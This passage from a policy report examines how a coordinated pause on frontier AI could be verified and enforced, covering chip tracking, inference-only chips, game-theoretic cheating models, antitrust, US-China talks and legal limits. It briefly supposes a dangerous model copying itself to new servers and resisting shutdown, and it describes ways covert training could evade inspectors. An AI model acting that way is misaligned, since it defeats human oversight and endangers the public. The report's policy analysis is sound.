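Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions. Verification looks most promising for established developers and least promising for governments. For now, a government needs both chips and scarce experts for most AI research, and other countries might notice if well-known experts disappeared from public life. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a government will need only the chips.

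### Stopping the chips instead of the research

A pause can become easier to break over time, even if everyone obeys it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses Plan A, in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Inspectors count the chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. But both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier in less time. Suppose one side could complete a forbidden training run in four years with 1% of its compute. If its compute doubled every year, then two years into the pause the same share could finish the run in one year, leaving the other side much less time to notice and react.

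In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" to stop this growth. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which lack certain operations that training requires. Some of these chips could have the design and parameters of one approved model built into their circuits. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones became available. People could keep using AI, but the training of new frontier models would stop for perhaps ten years.

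This approach appeals to a drafter because inspectors would mostly check what factories produce and would not have to decide whether a 20% saving in compute is "dramatic". Three of the authors, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and Fithian, summarised the case in an op-ed published in English in Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. They point to chipmaking equipment as well as chips. ASML's most advanced machines take 20 trucks and three cargo planes to deliver, and their mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss. According to Fithian, China can build the next-best type of machine but still needs other components from abroad.

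The scale of frontier training also makes it harder to hide. Fithian says that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. In the Mint op-ed, he and his colleagues estimate that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone cheating would have to pretend throughout that time that the chips were earning money from inference.

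The proposal acknowledges that it depends on finding most of the existing chips. Until enough inference-only chips exist, inspectors would also have to stop people from training on the old ones, using verification tools that Fithian says are still in development. He also says China has less hardware than OpenAI, but Epoch AI's rough estimates for the end of 2025 put China slightly ahead. Either way, China has more than enough chips for a run the size of Astra's, so the pause would have to rely on how hard it is to divert them unnoticed.

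Better algorithms are a greater threat to a ten-year pause. If the compute needed to match Astra fell by a factor of 2.23 a year, the lowest rate discussed earlier, about 33 chips could do after ten years what 100,000 did at the start. Satellites can still find a site with 10,000 chips, but to keep the requirement above that number for ten years, training efficiency would have to improve by less than about 26% a year. The paper acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on these gains. They might slow considerably if few people could test new methods on a large scale, but limiting chips would not guarantee that.

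The new chips also wouldn't stop AI systems from doing research. Holliday argues that recursive self-improvement through training would be infeasible on them, whether a person or a model directed the training. But an approved model could still use them to write code and think about better algorithms, and a group with a few old chips could test the results. This might not matter much during a pause of a year or two, but over ten years governments would probably need to restrict research as well, or approve only models that are poor at it.

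The proposal would allow some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", for declared and transparent work. That would let safety researchers continue, but inspectors would have to judge each project, so they would still have to define permitted research, though on a smaller scale. Building a model's parameters into a chip is also risky, because if someone found a dangerous flaw after factories had made millions of copies, the developer might have to add outside safeguards or replace the hardware.

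### How governments could lose the ability to check

None of these methods is certain to remain available. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI, and judges how reversible each one is.

| How hard it would be to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI or stronger inference; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of models that can survive without human help |
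| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread over many sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

These are Barnett's judgements, and he gives no probabilities. Several of the developments reinforce each other. For example, if states lose track of many chips, better algorithms become more dangerous because more people have unmonitored hardware to run them on.

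Chips could spread through ordinary purchases by small companies and universities. Governments might also stockpile them if they expected a ban. Smuggled chips are especially hard to recover because they are often missing from the records investigators would use. Each state would also have to convince its rivals that its military sites contain no secret AI programme, which is difficult even for a state that has none.

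Spreading a training run over many small sites would weaken the limit on unmonitored clusters, and frontier companies continue to publish research on how to do this efficiently. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or allowing fewer chips in each, but every reduction in the permitted size would bring more ordinary users under inspection. Internet providers could look for suspicious transfers between sites, but Barnett warns that a competent adversary might hide them.

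In the worst case, inspectors fail to prevent someone from building a dangerous model. The model could probably run on a cluster too small for the rules to cover, so checking the largest data centres would no longer be enough. If it could also copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down, even disabling parts of the internet might not stop it.

Barnett recommends that governments act before any decision to pause. They could identify stockpiles of chips, encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and limit exports of chip-making machines. He considers the cost relatively small, and the measures would also help a government that only wanted to slow or steer AI. He concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise in advance a model that would make the present approach useless.

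Some of the measures have to be built into chips from the start. Barnett wants new chips to work only if they securely confirm their location, with no way for the owner to switch off the check. This could begin with the next generation of chips, but inspectors would still need other ways to find the millions already sold.

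## Getting rival companies and states to stop together

Even perfect inspections would not give anyone a reason to stop. A company or state will pause only if it expects to do better by pausing than by carrying on, and that depends on what its rivals do.

### Why each side carries on

The table shows the problem for two countries, using illustrative numbers from *Agreements Have a Clock* by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University. Higher numbers are better.

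| | Country B pauses | Country B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country A pauses | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| Country A continues | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

Countries A and B both prefer a joint pause to a race. But if B pauses, A gets 3.2 by continuing and 2.5 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1.0 by continuing and 0.6 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so without an agreement they can check, both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI companies as well as countries.

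Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over the technology is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one advances alone and gets all of it. Gan sets the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is then worth (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and advancing alone is worth (1 − 0.2) × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

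The incentives depend on the assumed risks. Under the same formulas, a joint pause is worth 2.8 and a race 2.2 to a government that sees no risk of catastrophe, so it would gain only 0.6 from the pause instead of 1.5. It could get 4.2 by advancing alone. A government that put the risk of advancing alone above 34% would prefer to pause as long as its rival did. It would still race if the rival raced, so it would need only reassurance that the rival would pause too. Much of the public argument about AI's dangers therefore also affects whether a pause is possible.

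### Terms that suit some parties better than others

Real rivals also start from different positions. If everyone stops where they are, the leader stays ahead, which a follower may find unacceptable. But an equal limit on compute would make the United States give up far more than China, because the United States has about seven times as much AI compute.

How much a pause would hurt a company depends largely on how it earns money. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling access to their existing models during a pause on training. A company with a weaker model needs the next one to win customers, so the same pause would hurt it more. A ban on releasing new models would hurt publishers of open-weight models most, because they reach users by releasing models. The waiting period that Amodei wants between models would keep American companies in the same order, but a Chinese company outside the rule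 could gain on all of them with each new generation.

These differences make it hard to judge anyone's motives. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for stock-market listings in the summer before they called for slower progress. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused the two companies of forming a duopoly. A slowdown might protect their lead, but it could also make it harder to justify valuations of around a trillion dollars, so their finances alone don't show whether they are sincere.

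### From a pledge to pause alone to a plan for everyone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to stop development on its own if it lacked those safeguards, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

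The change fits the table, because a company can stop for a while without losing its place if it is well ahead, but not if the race is close. But if two companies are level and both adopt this policy, neither will pause, however worried they are. A close race is also when each is most tempted to cut corners. Even so, Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own, so the new policy does not rule out stopping alone.

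In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law requires it.
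3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. A company that takes this step gives up little of its lead, and the second step becomes easier because companies would have more reason to trust each other's promises. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

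According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft of models. He doesn't want a pause in the sense used here. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", five months after his company asked for the option of a temporary pause.

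Neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's whole plan in his reply, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under that arrangement, a company could still use its best models to build better ones, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow.

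Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because nobody will buy a dangerous product. He also distinguished giving up on better cars from declining to sell faster ones until they are safe. His argument about incentives works for faults that customers notice, but less well for the Hugging Face break-in that helped prompt Amodei's essay, because that happened during an internal test, before there was a product to buy.

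Amodei hopes that competition can also improve safety. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He believes that even the best of those practices are inadequate. If so, improving them does not justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

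### Whether competition law allows it

The US Sherman Act forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a standard example. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a promise to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei anticipated this and asked for a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

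Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They say the companies made an illegal agreement that will make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence is the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark about not waiting (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint also cites the employees' July letter. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. A court would have to decide whether leaders who praised the same essay on the same day had agreed to anything and, if so, whether the agreement harmed competition.

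Lawyers quoted by Clubic disagree about the second question. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output, and that the law protects restrictions that are secondary to a legitimate joint purpose. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies harmed their case by talking about speed, when they could have worked together on safety tests, with slower releases as a side effect.

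Joint standards can also create legal risks. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because, after developing emissions technology together, they agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. AI companies could face similar penalties if they agreed not to exceed a shared safety standard.

Existing exemptions help only partly. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages that partners in a joint research venture may owe, but Congress wrote it for companies that do research together, and it leaves out most agreements that restrict the partners' other research. The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad new exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal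 Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement between American companies to pause. It would matter much less if Congress ordered all of them to stop, because a company that obeys a statute has not made a deal with its rivals. A government can solve the prisoner's dilemma this way for the companies under its control, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China.

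### What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

In September, President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. He called the prospect of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence". In the table's terms, he places a high value on control and a low value on the risk, which makes a joint pause unattractive to him.

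Chinese state newspapers read Amodei's plan as an attempt to keep China behind. China Daily compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, which saw the plan as an attempt to exclude China from AI governance and preserve American dominance. Amodei's demand for tighter chip controls gives this reading some support. The Chinese government would have little reason to join a slowdown meant to preserve its rival's lead.

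The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, each published its own account of the agreement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". Both accounts mention a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the State Council's account does not use it.

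In November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would warn each other promptly of serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

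Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. China's official news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, reported more generally that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

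At the same summit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A day later he announced "joint guardrails" with China, and he also said both leaders wanted moderate safety rules, but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). The money matters to his calculation because, according to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and the AI race, in which he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

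None of these agreements limits AI development. An incident hotline helps with accidents, which both governments want to contain. It would do little against a secret project, because the government running the project would be the one expected to report it. The talks could still lead to something stronger if officials used them to work out common tests and definitions.

On 21 September, 22 presidents and prime ministers signed a call, initiated by Finland and Norway, for control of frontier AI. They want UN members to consider an institution that could enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa signed, but Hindustan Times did not find the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories. The countries that signed have less than a fifth of the world's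 AI compute. The text is not binding and specifies no thresholds, so it adds political pressure without changing what either leading country would gain or lose by stopping.

### Plan A and the time left to respond

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wrote Plan A, which includes a five-year pause starting in 2035. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and the pause begins when AI has reached the level of top human experts. Each country declares its compute, makes its research transparent, and accepts inspections.

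Gan tests whether an agreement of this kind would hold. In his worked example, the leader and the follower pause for 36 months once AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers. This pause is shorter than Plan A and starts at an earlier stage. If one of them secretly continues, the other must find out and restart in time.

The follower begins six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. It progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader, and the second source dries up as it draws closer. In the simplest version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time to catch up is

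time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is how many times faster the follower progresses by learning than by its own research at the moment the leader stops. If *δ* is 13.2% and *u* is 3.9, the catch-up time is 1.59 ÷ 0.132, or 12 months. Gan calculated both values from the AI Futures Project's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time rather than measuring them.

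The follower gets 2.5 from pausing honestly. If it cheats, it gets 3.2 unless the leader catches it in time, in which case both race and the follower gets 1.0. Monitoring therefore makes cheating not worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. If the catch-up time is shorter, inspectors must work faster to reach the same 32%, and Gan assumes that the cost rises in proportion.

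Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
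| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

In this example, a race is worth 1.0 to each country, so neither will agree to a pause worth less than that. The value of the pause falls to 1.0 after 18.9 months, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but inspections would cost more than the countries gain from the pause.

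Small changes to the example move that date a long way:

| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
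| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 months |
| The follower, still six months behind, has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

Shared safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month joint pause by about a third. He applies the same cut to the assumed 10% risk in the payoff table, which makes cooperation worth 2.6 and cheating less tempting by comparison. The 31.8-month figure for cheaper monitoring is the point where the model stops applying. With only 4.2 months of the pause left, the planned restart would come before the follower could catch up.

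In the model, chip controls can both help and hinder a pause. By slowing the follower's research, they give the leader more time to respond, which makes a pause safer for the leader. But if they also reduce the share of control the follower expects, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. A joint limit on new chips would not have this drawback, and it would stop growth in compute from shortening the follower's catch-up time.

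The payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the calibration are assumptions, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. His dates are useful for comparing terms, but they do not predict how long a treaty would last. The example also assumes that monitoring produces no false alarms and that even a brief loss of the lead is decisive. In his simulation, a leader that did not notice the cheating for the full 36 months would still reach the final level of capability first, because it has much more compute. If only that final level mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

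Greater danger does not necessarily make an agreement easier. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, an unrestrained rush to the most capable systems has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan uses the simulated risks from that scenario in the game, the leader at first prefers to stay paused even after it catches the follower cheating, because a race would be too dangerous. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart does not deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more believable, but at the original monitoring cost, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

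Cooperation depends on how long a rival would need to catch up when the pause begins, as well as on the payoffs. Scher and colleagues guessed that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in around six months, half the time in Gan's example. Cooperation in his example needs a catch-up time of at least 6.9 months, so at six months it would be impossible from the first day unless monitoring became cheaper or both countries valued the pause more.

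## Penalties, legal limits and the end of a pause

In Gan's example, the only consequence for a country caught cheating is that its rival starts racing again, which hurts both countries. A penalty that fell only on the cheat would make the pause easier to keep. If sanctions took another 0.5 from the follower's payoff whenever the leader caught it cheating in time, a 26% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter it, compared with 32% without sanctions.

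### Punishing companies and researchers

Article IX of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves the punishment of companies and researchers to each state. The penalties must be proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter, but the draft gives no amounts. The commentary cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which sets fines and prison terms for disclosing nuclear secrets. A footnote suggests that the parties could treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

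Fines alone might not stop a large company. If a forbidden model would earn it $10 billion and it sees a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $50 billion to deter it. Under the EU's AI Act, the highest fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $100 billion would risk a fine of at most $3 billion.

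Scher considers prison sentences plausible, and they would also deter the people a company needs for the work. He speculates that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That guess accounts for social stigma and lost investment as well as fear of punishment, and it depends on how credible enforcement is.

Even cutting research effort to 10% of its former level would make a large difference if progress were proportional to effort. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall by a factor of about 1.1 a year instead of 3 on a slow estimate of progress, or 1.5 instead of 60 on a fast one. A compute limit would need to fall tenfold only every 21 years in the slower case, and every five or six years in the faster one. But progress might well fall by less than effort, because AI agents could replace the researchers who obeyed the law. Criminal law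 would also do little to stop a government's own secret project, since the government would have to prosecute people for following its orders.

A criminal law also has to be clear, because American courts can strike one down if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. A prosecutor relying on the wording of Article VIII would have to convince a jury that the university group's optimiser, with its 20% saving, "dramatically" reduced the compute needed for superintelligence.

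Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work after their country collapsed. Paying $1 million a year to each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would cost $5 billion annually, which the American and Chinese governments could afford.

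### Punishing states

Article XI sets out what happens when one state suspects another. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but the drafters wanted a faster procedure because software spreads so quickly. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining state can take it to the Executive Council and ask for an inspection. Once the council finds a violation, it can:

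- impose additional monitoring or restrictions on the state's AI activities;
- require the state to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

The same measures apply to a state that mistreats whistleblowers.

The United States and China, the two states that matter most, can each veto the council's decisions, including a challenge inspection of their own sites. Article XI would therefore work mainly against smaller countries, and the two powers would have to rely on their own intelligence and on threats.

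Article XII lets a single state act without waiting for the council. If the state has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force. It may do this in countries that never signed as well as in those that did. Outside emergencies, trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. The state using force or sabotage must publicly explain its aim, stop once the threat has ended and take no territory. Other parties agree not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

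Enforcement against countries outside the agreement would begin with export controls on chips and the machines that make them. These controls would do little against a country that already had enough chips. In that case, the drafters expect sanctions and, as a last resort, force to matter.

Scher and colleagues justify the use of force by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed whether it allows a state to strike first. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and military action against Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to respond with, but a strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, whatever the parties had promised about retaliation.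 Scher and colleagues reply that states would defend themselves in this way with or without a treaty, and that clear rules make the threat more effective and harder to abuse.

### Nuclear secrecy

A democratic government that wants to stop research also needs a ban that its courts will uphold. In the United States, the main obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that it protects academic research on AI and probably commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. Classifying AI research as secret would be a prior restraint, an order that prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional unless publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

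The American government already claims this power over nuclear weapons. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that the Atomic Energy Act automatically makes a design secret, even if the person who worked it out never saw a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Under a similar law for AI, the university group's optimiser would become secret as soon as the group thought of it.

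In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public information. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin temporarily prohibited publication. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country also needs a large industry and skilled scientists to build such a bomb. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people could correct that later, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

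The ban lasted only months. Other publications printed the information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The Supreme Court never had to decide whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

Supporters of a pause can use much of Warren's reasoning, because they also fear an irreversible catastrophe and would be trying to gain time. The optimiser would not be enough to build a superintelligence in a basement, but it might save a covert project several weeks or months.

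However, Warren relied heavily on the Atomic Energy Act, and no such statute exists for AI. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass one, because American courts do not let agencies decide such important matters without clear authority. The harm would also be harder to prove. Everyone in the courtroom in 1979 knew that hydrogen bombs worked and what they could do. A court asked to suppress the optimiser would have to accept that someone might use it to train a much larger model, that the model might be dangerous, and that nobody would stop it in time. Each step is uncertain, so it would be hard to call the harm direct and immediate.

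The case also suggests that a method is hard to keep secret once several people have worked it out. Existing AI methods are public, and many new ones build on them in ways that other researchers could rediscover. A secrecy law would have the most effect on unpublished work inside companies, where few people know the details.

### Encryption code

American rules on encryption are a closer comparison, because encryption is software with many peaceful uses. For decades the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, then a student at Berkeley, challenged the rules so that he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. He won on appeal, but a larger panel of judges agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that ruling. The government then settled and let him publish. The ruling therefore has no legal force,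 although Lawfare notes that other courts have often cited it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption code on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department counted this as an export because foreigners could read the site. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but required a licence to export the same chapter electronically.

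In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form in which programmers write software. The judges said that code counts as speech even though it also makes a computer do things, but that this function affects how far the government may regulate it. They also said that national security can outweigh the right to publish code, but only if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules at issue met this test. It sent the case back to the lower court because the government had since relaxed the rules.

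The US government had commercial reasons to relax its export controls on encryption. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing business because they had to sell weaker versions abroad. In 1996 President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department, and in 2000 his administration dropped most restrictions on retail and open-source products. Useful AI methods would create similar pressure to end a pause, and the pressure would grow as more companies came to depend on them.

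*Junger* suggests that a court would treat both the optimiser's source code and the paper describing it as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's parameters, which people cannot read as they read source code. That question is still open, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026) devote a paper to it, *Securing the Weights*. Mark and Scher also expect courts to accept a licence for releasing models more readily than a ban on publishing research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which presents their analysis on the page *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes it as a starting point outside its team's expertise.

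Export controls would enforce only part of a pause, because they stop people from sharing a method with foreigners but let an American company keep using it at home. They can still restrict research inside the United States, because US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export. A company might therefore need a licence before some of its staff could read their colleagues' code.

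### The law in Europe and China

European law protects research too, but it leaves governments more room to restrict it. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research shall be free of constraint, but governments may limit that freedom by law if the limit is necessary and proportionate. European judges examine bans on publication closely but do not start from the American presumption that such bans are illegal. A narrow ban on certain training methods might therefore be upheld in Europe but struck down in the United States. Existing European export controls would not help, because they exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public.

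China's constitution also mentions the freedom to do research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it. The government can restrict a technology by adding it to a list, as it did in 2020 when it began requiring an export licence for algorithms that recommend content to individual users. This gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

These differences could make a joint pause harder to negotiate. An American researcher could win the right to publish in court despite a treaty, because a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. China would then be bound by a promise that the United States could not fully keep. China could ban publication quickly, but the United States would worry that Chinese researchers might continue in secret. Running a data centre is not speech, so a treaty that relied mainly on limits on chips and training would avoid much of this trouble.

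### The objection that enforcement would lead to tyranny

Some opponents of a pause fear that enforcing it worldwide would create a permanent dictatorship. They doubt that voluntary cooperation would last, because any country that broke a long pause could become enormously rich. They compare the problem to tax havens, which survive although most governments would like to close them. Cheating would also get cheaper. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, which suggests that a computer as capable as a person could one day be small and inexpensive. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers and suppress scientific ideas everywhere. The opponents expect the damage to outlast the pause, just as East Germans' political views still differ from those of West Germans decades after reunification.

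Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse some of the measures they propose, such as tracking researchers and gathering chips in central sites, but they argue that continuing without a pause is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with hardly any public oversight. A pause would give societies time to decide who should control it. They also point out that the US government already inspects nuclear sites and carries out extensive surveillance. As safeguards, they suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared international control.

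The reply is strongest for a short pause, because at present inspectors would mainly watch large data centres and a limited number of experts, which is far from a police state. It is weaker for a pause lasting decades, because cheaper computing would bring more people under surveillance. The drafters agree that monitoring consumer computers would be wrong, and they restrict research partly to avoid ever having to do it. If those restrictions failed, governments would have to choose between abandoning the pause and imposing the surveillance that opponents fear.

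The draft also shares control less widely than the reply suggests. The United States and China would interview researchers in other countries and receive everything the agency learned, unfiltered. Other states could propose amendments, but only the Executive Council could adopt them. The agreement would give two foreign governments considerable power over a researcher in Brazil or India, who would have little means of appeal.

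### Who decides when the pause ends

A pause can end on a date, after a scientific finding or by a political decision. The choice matters most when people cannot agree, because it determines whether the pause then continues or ends.

| Condition | Example | Who decides | If nobody can agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Plan A's restart in 2040 | The drafters, in advance | Development resumes |
| Scientific finding | Broad agreement that development will be safe, as in the 2025 superintelligence statement | Experts, chosen by someone | The pause continues |
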